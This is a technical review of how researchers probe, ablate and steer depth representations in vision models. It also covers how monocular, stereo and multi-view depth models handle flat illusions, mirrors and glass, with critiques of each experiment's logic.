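Sanghavi ran an ablation on the image classifier described earlier. The linear probe predicts the depth of a patch as w·h + b, where h is the patch's features, w the probe's weights and b a constant. Sanghavi removed the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length one. The probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions had little effect. Sanghavi concludes that the network concentrates depth in a single direction.

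But one line of algebra gives the result in advance:

w·h′ + b = w·h − (h·ŵ)(w·ŵ) + b = w·h − w·h + b = b

After the edit, the probe outputs the same depth, b, for every patch of every image. If b is 1 metre, the probe now assigns 1 metre to patches it had placed at 2 and 4 metres. A linear probe trained on shuffled labels, or on a network with random weights, would also output a constant depth after the same kind of edit. The rise in the probe's error therefore can't show whether the network uses depth.

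The comparison with random directions doesn't fix this. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Removing it barely touches w·h. (Sanghavi gives the effect as less than 1%, although the reported averages rise by 9% for the input vectors and 1.6% at layer 6.)

Removing the direction raised the error from 0.88 to 2.29 metres at layer 5, but only to 1.31 metres at layer 6. After the edit, each probe outputs a constant, so its error depends only on that constant and the true depths in the test images. The constant at layer 6 must be a better guess for a typical room. Sanghavi suggests that layer 6 may spread depth over several directions, but the difference in error is not evidence for this.

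Sanghavi also answers the charge of circularity by removing the direction gradually. The error rose smoothly, and Sanghavi argues that it would have risen erratically if the probe had picked an arbitrary direction. If the edit removes a fraction α of the component along w, however, the probe's output becomes

(1 − α)w·h + b

which slides in a straight line from the original prediction to b, whatever w is. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the mean squared error on the training images rises by exactly α² times the average of (w·h)². The curve is smooth even if the labels are meaningless.

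In a list of limitations, Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation shows that the direction matters to the probe, but not that the model uses depth to classify. Sanghavi adds that a causal claim would need the category scores. A better experiment would remove the direction at layer 8, run the remaining four layers, and compare the scores with those after removing other directions that carry as much of the features' variance. Researchers would also need to train new probes on the edited features, because depth might still be readable from directions that the first probe did not use.

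### How long a patched depth signal lasts

Sanghavi's second experiment is more informative. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced only the component along w in one image with the component from the other. Probes at later layers then measured how far the predicted depth had moved towards that of the other image:

| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Last layer |
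|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 11 | 48% | – | – | 48% |

The effect at the patched layer is 100% by construction, but the later values are measured, and they show that a change at layer 8 largely survives the next layer. Sanghavi interprets the gradual decline as a sign that each layer partly recomputes depth.

Alternatively, the change may stay in the vector even if nothing responds to it, because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. The next probe's reading would then change to the extent that its direction lines up with w. The 76% could therefore mainly reflect the similarity between the probe directions at layers 8 and 9, and the decline could reflect the directions becoming less similar. Comparing the directions would help settle this. All these measurements come from probes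 on the patch vectors. Sanghavi did not measure the category scores, which the classifier computes from its separate extra vector.

*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) has the same weakness, because it measures the effect of its intervention with a probe and not with the model's answers. Researchers added a vector along the probe's spatial axis in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The probe's estimate of an object's position moved in the intended direction 90% of the time, and about 82 times as far as with a control vector of equal length. The paper nevertheless presents this as strong causal evidence that the model uses the spatial directions.

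### Editing the viewing direction in an image generator

*Beyond the Training Cameras* measures how interventions on PixArt-α affect both probe estimates and finished pictures. In this image generator, a plane in the features encodes the viewing direction of two spheres. Ding edited this plane at block 6 (a block is a layer) in the patches at the centre of each sphere, then used decoders trained on unedited features to estimate the viewing direction at later blocks. The table gives the decoders' average errors in degrees and the size of the change in the model's output, which is a prediction of the noise in the image.

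| Edit at block 6 | Next block | Block 12 | Last block | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 3.75 |
| Remove six other directions with at least as much variance | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 14.28 |
| Rotate the direction by 180 degrees | 95.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 2.61 |
| Make a shift of the same size in a random plane | 27.1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 1.71 |

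Removing the plane raised the error at the next block from about 7 to 37 degrees (random guessing would give 90), while removing the control directions barely changed it. Unlike in the classifier ablation, the algebra doesn't guarantee this result, because the decoders read later blocks. Those blocks evidently get much of their direction information from the plane, but they also get some from elsewhere, since the error fell back to 13 degrees by the last block.

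The rotation comes closer to testing misrepresentation because it writes a false viewing direction into the features. If later blocks kept that direction, the error should approach 180 degrees. The error was 95 degrees at the next block, roughly midway between the old and new directions, and then fell as the original direction returned, so later blocks did not keep the false direction.

The change in output is also evidence against a central role for the plane. Removing the plane changed the noise prediction only about a quarter as much as removing the control directions did, even though the direction decoders depended far more on the plane than on the control directions.

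Ding then tried to change the camera direction in finished pictures. For 16 rendered scenes, Ding ran the generator backwards to find noise from which it should reproduce each picture. This worked for eight, and Ding excluded the rest. During regeneration, the program reset the plane to the requested direction at every step and at blocks 2 to 12. Ding measured the result by finding the most similar true render of the same scene.

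When Ding requested a 90-degree turn, the view moved by 1.9 degrees on average and 7.2 at most. For a 180-degree turn, the average was 1.0 degrees and the maximum 4.5. The spheres' sizes also indicate that the edits failed to turn the view: in the true renders, the 90-degree turn typically reduced the blue sphere's area relative to the red one's by about 61%, but in the edited pictures the ratio rose by about 7%. The edits did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground.

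A second method adjusted the picture itself during generation until a probe's output matched the requested direction. At high strength, the output came within 10 degrees of the target, but the camera had not moved. Moderate edits only changed the colour of the spheres, and stronger ones also damaged the floor and lighting. An intervention can therefore produce the intended probe output without making the intended change to the picture, which is a good reason to distrust results measured only with a probe.

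### An edit that did change the layout

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, had more success with an early version of Stable Diffusion. They trained linear probes to predict the depth map of the picture the model was generating. The labels were the depths that MiDaS, the depth model from the earlier comparison, estimated from the finished pictures.

They then shifted each depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide, and adjusted the model's features until the probes output the shifted map. They did this in all the self-attention layers, but only during the first three of 15 denoising steps. The model generated the rest of the picture from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and MiDaS estimated the depth of the result. Over 1,855 edits, the median difference from the requested map was 0.63, compared with 1.02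 for the unedited pictures. (The numbers have no unit, because MiDaS gives only relative inverse depth.)

This result shows that features from which a probe can read depth help determine the picture. It isn't circular, because an independent model measured the finished picture. But shifting a depth map also shifts every outline in it, so the image generator might have followed the outlines without treating the values as distances. In a companion experiment, Chen and colleagues edited only a mask marking the main object, with no depth values, and this also moved objects. The overlap with the requested mask was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 without the edit.

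A smaller experiment separates depth from position somewhat better. Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and gave it increasing distances. The object appeared in the picture and moved farther back, sometimes with more blur. In one example it also became smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk it in the edited depth map to respect perspective, so its size could have come from the outline. The blur is harder to explain by the outline. They edited each map by hand, so they give examples but no overall score.

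### Why the two edits had different effects

Ding's explanation is that the plane exists only at the objects, while the floor, shadows and background also determine the viewpoint. Results from the second steering method support this. The spheres filled 5% of the generator's internal image but received 42% of the adjustment, about 14 times as much per unit of area as the floor and background. It was easier to produce the desired probe reading by repainting the spheres than by changing the perspective of the whole scene. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, edited the features across the entire picture.

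The two experiments also started from different noise. Chen and colleagues began with random noise, before the model had settled on a layout, and found that editing only the later steps could not effectively move objects. Ding began with noise chosen to reproduce the original picture, so it already contained the old viewpoint. Applying the edit at every step may not have been enough to overcome that.

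The requested changes also differed in difficulty. Moving a layout sideways can leave the objects much as they were, whereas turning the camera has to change sizes, shadows and the floor pattern together. The models have different architectures too. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. It would be useful to repeat Chen and colleagues' edit only in the patches of the main object. If the layout then stopped moving, Ding's explanation would look much stronger.

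### Interventions on models that output depth

Recent studies of models that estimate 3D structure from several photographs have measured the models' own output. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) tested VGGT, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. A point in one photograph lies somewhere along a line of sight, which appears as a line in the second photograph, so the matching point must fall on that line. The researchers calculated these lines from the camera positions each model output and measured how far the true matches were from them.

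Bratulić and colleagues then switched off attention heads, the parallel units of a self-attention step, that were good at matching points between the photographs. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one layer caused substantial errors, while disabling heads in random early or late layers made no significant difference. The models therefore need these heads to locate the cameras. The researchers caution that the heads may also have other functions, so the errors don't prove that matching alone produces the geometry.

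*RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to speed up VGGT, also examined depth. The team first predicted the true depth of each patch from its position, colour and edge strength. They then took the 10% of patches where this prediction was worst and removed them from the model's features. In scenes with plenty of 3D structure, this changed the depth output elsewhere in the image 2.1 times as much as removing random patches did, but in a flatter scene only 1.1 times as much. Removing the patches with the strongest image edges also had less effect than removing the poorly predicted ones.

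This links the output to more than a few simple image cues, but it doesn't show that the model represents one shape. The selected patches cluster at object boundaries, and losing a boundary could disrupt a depth map in many ways. The same study found that skipping the exchange of information between photographs in the last layers preserved the reconstructed surfaces but ruined the camera positions. Two outputs of one network can therefore depend on different parts of it.

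These models can match points between views, which a model with a single photograph cannot do. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) describes an intervention on a single-image model that has separate branches for different visual cues and merges their estimates into one depth map. Removing the colour branches changed the map more locally than removing the others did. This shows how much each branch contributes, but the model was built to combine cues, so the result can't show whether an ordinary depth model does the same.

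All of these experiments remove or disrupt something, which shows what a model's output depends on. None of them replaces one shape with another to see whether the output changes to match.

### Replacing the pit with a pavement

Steering could provide such a test for the chalk drawing. A researcher would first use ordinary scenes to find how a depth model's features for real pits differ from those for level ground. They would then shift the features from "pit" to "level" across the whole drawing and its rim, and let the model produce a new depth map. If the model represents a pit and uses that shape, the whole map should change to match the pavement column of the earlier table. If only the dark patch moves closer, separate cues are a better explanation.

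Stopping halfway would reveal more. The possible results differ at two rows of the image:

| Result of the halfway edit | Depth at row 400 | Depth at row 350 |
|---|---|---|
| A pit a quarter of a metre deep | 4.38 m | 5.00 m |
| The average of the two depth maps | 4.38 m | 4.64 m |
| The original half-metre pit | 5.00 m | 5.00 m |
| The level pavement | 3.75 m | 4.29 m |

In the first case, the foot of the back wall moves from row 400 to row 350, exactly as it must in a shallower pit. That would be good evidence that the model uses the pit's depth to determine the rest of the shape. The second result would suggest that the model only blends two maps. A sudden switch from the third result to the fourth as the edit gets stronger would fit a model that holds two alternatives.

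A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because the halfway point may be a state that the model does not normally produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) distinguishes steering in a straight line between two activations from steering along the curved surface where activations normally lie. In Ding's plane, for example, opposite viewing directions lie on opposite sides of a loop, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the loop, which corresponds to no direction. It would be safer to steer through features recorded from real pits of intermediate depth.

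The same edit would work on a classifier, where we would measure the change in category scores. If new probes confirm that the hollow is gone and the classifier still outputs "manhole cover", the label did not depend on the hollow.

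## What do depth models report when a flat surface looks solid?

Replacing a pit with a pavement inside a depth model makes sense only if the model outputs a pit in the first place. Three image collections, 3D-Visual-Illusion, MonoTrap and 3D-Mirage, test this with flat surfaces that look solid. Depth models that work from a single image often output relief that isn't there. Stereo matching, which compares two side-by-side views, mostly finds the flat surface but fails on mirrors and glass. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

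### Paint, mirrors and glass

Some of the illusions that Yao and colleagues collected are paintings, prints and screens. Their light comes from the surface that carries the image, so a second view reveals where that surface is. If two cameras are 6 centimetres apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point Z metres away shifts by 0.06 × 1,000/Z = 60/Z pixels between their images. A chalk mark on pavement 3.75 metres away shifts by 16 pixels, whatever the drawing shows. If the drawing showed a pit and the pit were real, the same line of sight would end 5 metres away at the foot of its back wall, and that point would shift by 12 pixels.

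When cameras face a mirror, stereo matching measures the depth of the reflection instead of the glass. Suppose a mirror hangs 1 metre in front of the cameras and reflects a lamp 2 metres from the glass. The lamp appears 2 metres behind the glass, 3 metres from the cameras, and shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. A mark on the glass would shift by 60 pixels, but a clean mirror has no marks, so stereo matching places the lamp 3 metres away. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) compares the result to a window into a second room. Window panes cause a similar error because the cameras see through them to whatever lies behind.

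### How Yao and colleagues obtained the true depths

3D-Visual-Illusion contains almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images. Nearly all of them are for training, and most come from web videos of scenes that nobody measured. Yao and colleagues constructed flat "true" values for these in four steps:

1. Depth Anything V2 estimates the inverse depth of the whole frame. Inside the illusions, its values were completely wrong.
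2. A person marks the illusion and a support region, which is a bare part of the same surface.
3. A program fits a plane to the disparities in the support region. It repeatedly picks three points at random, finds the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. It keeps the plane with the most support and refits it to those points. This procedure is known as RANSAC.
4. The program extends the plane across the illusion and replaces the wrong values.

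With the two cameras above, bare paving would have a disparity of 22 pixels at row 550 and 10 pixels at row 250. The plane through these values gives 16 pixels at row 400, which replaces the pit's value of 12. The method works if the picture and its surroundings lie in one plane and Depth Anything V2 is right about the surroundings.

The web videos show only one view, so the program creates the other by shifting each pixel by its corrected disparity. A stereo network that uses these pairs is therefore trained on views made to agree with a flat surface.

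The test images don't depend on such estimates. Yao and colleagues recorded 617 frames of painted, printed and on-screen illusions in 72 real scenes, using a stereo camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light. For mirrors and glass, they used Booster, an existing collection of indoor stereo images with many shiny and transparent objects.

### How many pixels are wrong?

The main score is the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. The table gives the average error in pixels in brackets after it. RAFT-Stereo is a stereo matching network, and DUSt3R and VGGT are the multi-view reconstruction models from the previous section. "Aligned" means the researchers fitted Depth Pro's output to the true values with one scale and one shift.

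| Model | Painted, printed and screen illusions | Booster, non-transparent regions | Booster, transparent regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 61% (5.8) | 47% (2.9) | 78% (7.2) |
| Depth Pro, aligned (one image) | 45% (4.4) | 53% (4.0) | 64% (6.0) |
| DUSt3R (several views) | 53% (6.7) | 47% (3.3) | 73% (8.7) |
| VGGT (several views) | 53% (6.2) | 32% (3.3) | 72% (10.8) |
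| RAFT-Stereo (two views) | 24% (1.6) | 13% (3.1) | 68% (9.6) |
| Yao and colleagues' combined model | 27% (1.8) | 10% (1.8) | 57% (7.3) |

The 61% score for Depth Anything V2 covers the whole image, so it is not the share of pixels where an illusion misled the model. The same model also misses the 2-pixel limit on 47% of the non-transparent pixels in Booster. Subtracting 47% from 61% would not isolate the effect of the illusions, because the two datasets use different cameras and resolutions.

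Shallow relief also stays within the limit. With the two cameras above, a false pit half a metre deep would exceed the limit over the lower three-quarters of the chalk drawing, but one less than about 17 centimetres deep would not exceed it anywhere.

In Booster's non-transparent regions, the multi-view model VGGT has nearly the same average error as RAFT-Stereo. On the illusions, VGGT's error is almost four times RAFT-Stereo's, although it also receives more than one view and could in principle use them to locate the painted surface. DUSt3R shows the same pattern. Yao and colleagues conclude that the multi-view models rely on what they have learned about single images even when matching across views would give the right answer.

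However, RAFT-Stereo may have had an advantage in training. Yao and colleagues write that they trained the models on SceneFlow, a set of computer-generated stereo pairs, and then fine-tuned them on 3D-Visual-Illusion, but they don't make clear which models they mean. SceneFlow is made for stereo networks, so RAFT-Stereo had probably been trained on illusions labelled as flat, while Depth Anything V2 and VGGT probably had not. Part of the gap between 24% and 61% could come from that training rather than from the second view.

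Depth Pro was off by more than 2 pixels on 87% of the illusion test set before alignment and on 45% after it. Much of its raw error was therefore in the distance and scale of the whole scene rather than in false relief.

On transparent surfaces, the share of pixels where RAFT-Stereo is off by more than 2 pixels rises from 13% to 68%. Depth Anything V2 exceeds that limit even more often, though its average error is smaller. Yao and colleagues' model combines stereo matching with Depth Anything V2. It uses a vision-language model to look for mirrors, windows and similar objects, and uses that model's features to estimate how much to trust the stereo result at each pixel. The combined model exceeds the 2-pixel limit less often than either source alone, but still does so on 57% of transparent pixels.

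### A stereo network without practice on illusions

MonoTrap, the test set in *Stereo Anywhere*, helps settle whether RAFT-Stereo needs special training. It has 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. Bartolomei and colleagues photographed the scenes with a stereo camera and measured the true depth with LiDAR. Their RAFT-Stereo model was trained only on SceneFlow.

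The researchers had to align the single-image models' outputs before scoring them, and did so in two ways. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true depth. The last column gives the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.05 of the true depth. Where a robust fit was used, this share was calculated after the fit.

| Model | Error, least-squares fit | Error, robust fit | Within a factor of 1.05 |
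|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 53.5% | 27.9% | 19.4% |
| Depth Pro | 47.8% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.0%, no fit | – | 77.1% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.5%, no fit | – | 80.3% |

Using a robust fit, again RANSAC, instead of least squares roughly halves the errors, although the models' predictions stay the same. Suppose a model is right about a bare floor and wrong about a painted hole. Least squares changes the scale and shift of the whole map to reduce the large error in the hole, which makes the floor wrong too. RANSAC searches for the largest set of pixels that agree on a scale and shift, which would usually be the real surroundings if the illusion is small.

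Even after the robust fit, the single-image models have four to six times the error of RAFT-Stereo. A second view therefore greatly reduces error on flat illusions, even for a network that was never trained on them.

Stereo Anywhere, the team's own network, receives Depth Anything V2's depth maps and the two photographs, so one of its inputs contains the false hole. During training, the researchers randomly corrupted either the matching evidence or the single-image evidence so that the network would learn to ignore whichever was unreliable. It did slightly better than RAFT-Stereo on MonoTrap, so it can evidently ignore the false hole. For mirrors, the researchers added a step that suppresses matches behind the glass.

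### Measuring false relief without measured depth

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *Photorealistic Phantom Roads in Real Scenes*, collected 468 photographs of illusions, four-fifths of them outdoors, and outlined each flat region by hand. Their collection, 3D-Mirage, has no depth measurements, but the outlined regions are known to be flat, so any bend in the predicted surface there is an error. They separately outlined and excluded real objects that stand inside an illusion, such as a person on a street painting.

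For every photograph, the researchers made four crops around the illusion, which gives 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop. Each model estimates depth for both. The scoring then works as follows:

- Normalise the output of each view, so that its 1st percentile becomes 0 and its 99th becomes 1. The latest version of the paper does this within the illusion region.
- At each pixel, measure the second difference: the sum of two opposite neighbours minus twice the pixel itself, both vertically and horizontally. It is zero wherever the values change linearly, and large at folds and steps.
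- For the curvature score, keep only the tenth of the pixels in the region with the largest second differences. Add them up for the full view and for the crop, square the two totals, add the squares and take the root. A second term combines the two views at each pixel first.
- For the context score, drop the tenth of the pixels with the smallest second differences and average the rest in each view. Take the difference between the two averages, add the average difference pixel by pixel, and divide by √2.

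Nguyen and colleagues call these the Deviation Composite Score and the Confusion Composite Score. Lower scores are better, and scores near zero on both would mean a flat region in both views.

The curvature score has no natural unit. The second term in its formula is defined as an average over pixels, but an average of such small numbers could not reach the reported values. For the large version of Depth Anything V2, the first term is 489 and the second is 506, which is consistent with a sum over pixels. If the term is a sum, a region that covers more pixels would tend to get a higher score even if the predicted shape is the same.

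To check that the scores respond to illusions, Nguyen and colleagues used an image editor, Google's Nano Banana, to replace the deceptive pattern in four of the scenes with a plausible plain surface. Over 16 crops, the curvature score was 861 for the originals and 54 for the edited versions. Adding noise to the edited images raised their curvature score to at most 65. The context score was 0.00074 for the originals and 0.00014 for the edited versions.

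This rules out cropping and mild noise as the main causes, at least in four scenes. But the editor removed the painted lines along with the depicted scene, and a model might output a ridge along any strong line. A better control would keep equally strong lines that depict nothing solid, such as a hopscotch grid.

### The same road with and without its surroundings

In one driving scene with a deceptive pattern on the road, Depth Anything V2 outputs a flat road when given the whole photograph but large obstacles when given only the patterned stretch. Comparing crops with full views gave similar results for other models. For all the versions of Depth Anything that the researchers plotted, second differences were usually larger in the crop than in the full view.

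The output depends on the surroundings as well as the pattern, and the surroundings often help to flatten it. A version of Depth Anything V2 for outdoor scenes sometimes predicted a flat surface despite an illusion when the crop still contained a pavement edge or the horizon. These features may be clues that the pattern lies on a road, or they may only make the picture resemble the street scenes in the training data.

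The context score does not show whether the two views give the same shape, because it uses only the size of each second difference, not its sign. A dent in the full view and an equally deep bump in the crop could get a perfect score.

### What the normalisation discards

Relative depth models have no common unit, so some normalisation is necessary, but normalising within the region largely removes the height of the false relief. Suppose a mural covers a wall that faces the camera, 5 metres away. One model outputs a recess half a metre deep, which would matter to a robot, and another outputs a recess with the same outline but only 5 millimetres deep, which would not. The normalisation stretches both to run from 0 to 1, so they get practically the same score.

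A pavement that recedes from the camera keeps some of the height, because its own slope fills part of the range. The chalk pit shows how much. In inverse depth, the fold where the pit's floor meets its back wall gives these values:

| Depth of the false pit | Change of slope at the fold | Range within the drawing | Normalised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.00050 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| 5 cm | 0.00065 | 0.123 | 0.0053 |

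The score measures how sharp the fold is, so a pit a tenth as deep still gets more than half the response, and a blurred pit gets a lower, and therefore better, score than a crisp one of the same depth. This affects comparisons between models. The first Depth Anything scored much lower than the second, 495 against 995 for the large versions in the paper's original release. After looking at the outputs, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the newer model's false relief is more detailed.

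The level pavement is linear only in inverse depth, so a model that outputs depth would score above zero even for a right answer unless someone first converts its output to inverse depth.

Every plane has a second difference of zero, so a low score doesn't guarantee a correct surface. A vertical board across the road would score as well as the road. The mid-sized outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 often made this kind of error, filling the illusion with a patch at nearly constant depth, as if an obstacle stood there. The large outdoor version had about a quarter less curvature than the smaller ones, but in difficult cases this was because it predicted smooth patches that matched neither the road nor the depicted scene. The researchers warn that its depth maps can be worse even when its scores are better.

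Measuring the false relief against the surroundings would preserve much of this information. A researcher could extend the plane of the bare road across the drawing and report how far the model's surface departs from that plane, as a fraction of the camera's height. This would distinguish a deep pit from a shallow one and detect the vertical board.

### Teaching a model that the drawing is flat

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the false relief from Depth Anything V2 with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. A 1,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has four million entries. Its correction is the product of a 1,000 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,000 matrix, which together have 80,000 entries. The team trained about four million parameters across the whole network.

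Inside the illusion, the training objective penalised second differences in the output and pulled it towards planes fitted to the original model's depth in a thin ring just outside the illusion. Elsewhere, it penalised departures from the original model's output. Training used one ordinary street image for every four illusion images and made a single pass through the data.

In the latest version of the paper, this reduced the curvature score from 995 to 59 and the context score from 0.00147 to 0.00019. The original release, where the repaired model scored 64, shows what each part contributed. The last column shows how often the model correctly picks the closer of two points in an NYUv2 photograph.

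| Version of Depth Anything V2 | Curvature score | Context score | Correct order of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 995 | 0.00147 | 90.1% |
| Repaired | 64 | 0.00020 | 89.7% |
| Repaired without the flattening part | 971 | 0.00143 | 90.2% |
| Repaired without the preserving part | 47 | 0.00020 | 88.0% |
| All encoder weights retrained | 29 | 0.00009 | 63.0% |

The model with the best illusion scores is the worst at ordinary depth, because a model that flattens everything also flattens illusions. Without the part that preserves real depth, the repaired model also flattened people, a car and a building near the drawings.

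Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the original model's general knowledge of scenes had overridden the local evidence, and that the repair makes the model rely on that evidence. The results support a narrower claim, that a small change to the encoder can remove most of the false relief while keeping most of the model's ability to order points by depth. They don't show what the model now relies on. It may have learned to use signs of a continuous flat surface, or it may have learned that things that look like street art are flat, which would replace the old prior knowledge with new prior knowledge.

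One failure points towards the second explanation. The repaired model still output relief for a painted cube that seems to stick out of the ground. The researchers attribute this to a lack of such illusions in the training data. If the model had learned to follow the real surface, it should matter less whether the paint suggests a hole or a cube.

The repair transferred to other illusions to some extent. On Yao and colleagues' test set, two variants that weighted the parts of the objective differently were off by more than 2 pixels on 29% and 30% of pixels. These figures can't safely be compared with the 61% in the earlier table, because the two papers report very different average errors for an unmodified Marigold on that test set (8.4 and 21.2 pixels). When applied to Marigold, the same repair cut the curvature score by 44%, but the share of pixels beyond the 2-pixel limit rose slightly,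 from 69.0% to 70.6%.

Real holes would be the most useful test, because a model that has learned that street art is flat might also predict a flat surface for a pothole with chalk around it. Nguyen and colleagues leave potholes and kerbs to future work.

### The picture or the surface it is on?

A model that outputs a pit for the chalk drawing is arguably right about what the drawing depicts, but all three collections count this as an error because they score models only against the physical surface the picture is on.

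Under the usual definition of the task, a depth model should report the flat surface. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) treats the distances in a depth map as physical distances. When a castle is pictured on paper or a pit is drawn on pavement, the only physical distance to measure is the distance to the paper or pavement.

Still, a single-image model receives only pictures. The photograph of the pavement is itself flat, and the model is supposed to ignore that flatness and report the depth of the scene. Yet it is also supposed to report the chalk drawing in that scene as flat, rather than as the pit it depicts. It can do so only if the photograph contains some sign of the real surface, such as a frame, a join between paving stones or a shoe on the drawing. If a crop removes every such sign, the image fits a real pit just as well.

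Linton (2025) draws a similar distinction for human vision, between experiencing the real world and perceiving pictures and films. In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary, outward-facing face. The effect is convincing in a film, but Linton objects that researchers want a theory of how people experience the real world. By that standard, every test of a single-image depth model tests picture perception.

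A mirror is a harder case because the definition leaves some doubt about which depth is correct. In the earlier example, the glass is 1 metre away and the lamp appears 3 metres away, while the real lamp stands 1 metre behind the cameras. A robot needs the distance to the glass, but a program that adds a virtual object to the reflection needs the lamp's apparent distance of 3 metres. Yao and colleagues found that single-image models may output either the mirror's surface or the reflected scene, and that they could not control which. This is partly why they used a different reconstruction method for their mirror videos.

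Stereo matching doesn't consistently report the depth of the physical surface either. It gives the depth of the paper for a printed picture of a room, but for a room reflected in a mirror, it gives the depth of the reflected room rather than the glass. In both cases it calculates where the lines of sight from the two cameras meet, so its errors at mirrors come from applying correct geometry to light that has changed direction.

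Only some of the errors in 3D-Mirage would count as correct if the target were the depicted scene instead of the flat surface. If a model fills a painted hole with a vertical patch, its output matches neither the pavement nor the hole. The noisy, incoherent depths that the mid-sized outdoor model produced for some crops also match neither target.

To separate these cases, a researcher could display a photograph with known depth on a screen, photograph the screen, and compare the model's output with both the screen and the original scene. If the output is flat and lies in the plane of the screen, the model has recovered the screen's surface. If it matches the original scene up to a positive scale and a shift, the model has recovered the depth shown in the picture. An output that matches neither is wrong by either standard.

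## Does a wrong output rest on one coherent shape?

When a depth model outputs a pit for the chalk drawing, its features may specify a pit, or several cues may each have shifted part of the depth map toward one. Telling these cases apart requires at least two readings that could contradict each other and a geometric rule that relates them.

### Slopes that add up around a loop

A surface normal determines two slopes: p, the change in depth for one step to the right, and q, the change for one step down. Wherever the surface has no breaks, p must change from row to row exactly as q changes from column to column:

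∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x

Mathematicians call this condition integrability. It is easiest to see on four neighbouring pixels in a square. Start at the top left, go around clockwise and add up the changes in depth, in millimetres:

| Step | Slopes that fit a surface | Slopes that fit none |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along the top | +2 | +2 |
| Down, on the right | +3 | +3 |
| Left, along the bottom | −1 | −2 |
| Up, on the left | −4 | −4 |
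| Total | 0 | −1 |

In the first case, the depths could be 100, 102, 105 and 104 millimetres, clockwise from the top left. The slope p falls from 2 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row, and q falls from 4 in the left column to 3 in the right column, so both change by −1. In the second case, q still falls by 1, but p is 2 in both rows. The path starts at the first pixel at 100 millimetres and returns to it at 99, so no four depths have these slopes.

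Ghrist and Ghrist (2026) prove a similar rule in *Impossible by Degrees* for elements with only two states, such as meshing gears that turn clockwise or anticlockwise. A consistent assignment exists exactly when the constraints cancel around every loop, which is why a ring of four gears turns and a ring of five locks. The proof also works for depth. A pixel's depth can be defined as the sum of the depth changes along a path to it from a fixed starting pixel. Two paths to the same pixel form a loop, so they give the same depth if every loop sums to zero.

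A depth map always passes this test, because the differences between its cells sum to zero around any loop. Normals calculated from the map pass for the same reason, so the slopes have to come from a separate normal probe.

With a real camera, a surface normal fixes the ratio between neighbouring depths, not their difference. If the surface faces up from row 400 to row 300, its depth must grow by a factor of 400/300, or 1.33, however far below the camera it lies. If the depth probe puts both rows at 5 metres, as on the back wall of the pit, while the normal probe gives "up", the two outputs correspond to different surfaces.

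Adding up slopes along two paths to the same point can give different results where a near surface hides a far one. Starting from the far edge of the pit, a path down the wall and along the floor reaches the near edge at 4 metres, while a path over the bare pavement beside the drawing reaches it at 3 metres. A coherent pit must have this one-metre jump at its near edge.

Probe errors also keep loops from closing. If each step has an independent error of typical size σ, the total is typically off by 2σ for a loop of four steps and by 20σ for a square loop with 100 steps on each side. A real inconsistency grows faster, because the total around a large loop equals the sum over all the small loops inside it. An inconsistency of 0.01σ per small loop, always in the same direction, would be too small to detect in any one of them but would add up to 100σ over the 10,000 small loops in that square.

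### Do depth and normal readings err together?

El Banani and colleagues compared the errors of the depth and surface-normal probes they had trained separately on DINOv2's features. On NYUv2 rooms, the two errors correlated at only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. One error therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other across images and less than 2% across pixels.

A single coherent shape can produce depth errors and normal errors in different places, so these low figures don't rule one out. If a model represents the half-metre pit, its normals are right on the floor, where its depths are at least a metre off. On the back wall, its normals are 90 degrees off, while its depth error shrinks to zero at the far edge. Over rows 500, 450, 350 and 300, the two errors have a correlation of about −0.8, although both follow from one shape. A better test would check whether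 the slopes implied by the depth probe match the normal probe's output.

El Banani and colleagues argue instead that the correlation is weak because depth and normals depend on different visual cues, even though the features share an underlying ability to represent the surface. The probes may also add errors, since each learns from different labels. A researcher could measure this by training each probe twice. If the errors of two depth probes correlated at 0.6 and those of two normal probes at 0.5, the correlation between depth and normal errors could hardly exceed √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55, so a result of 0.37 would look less weak.

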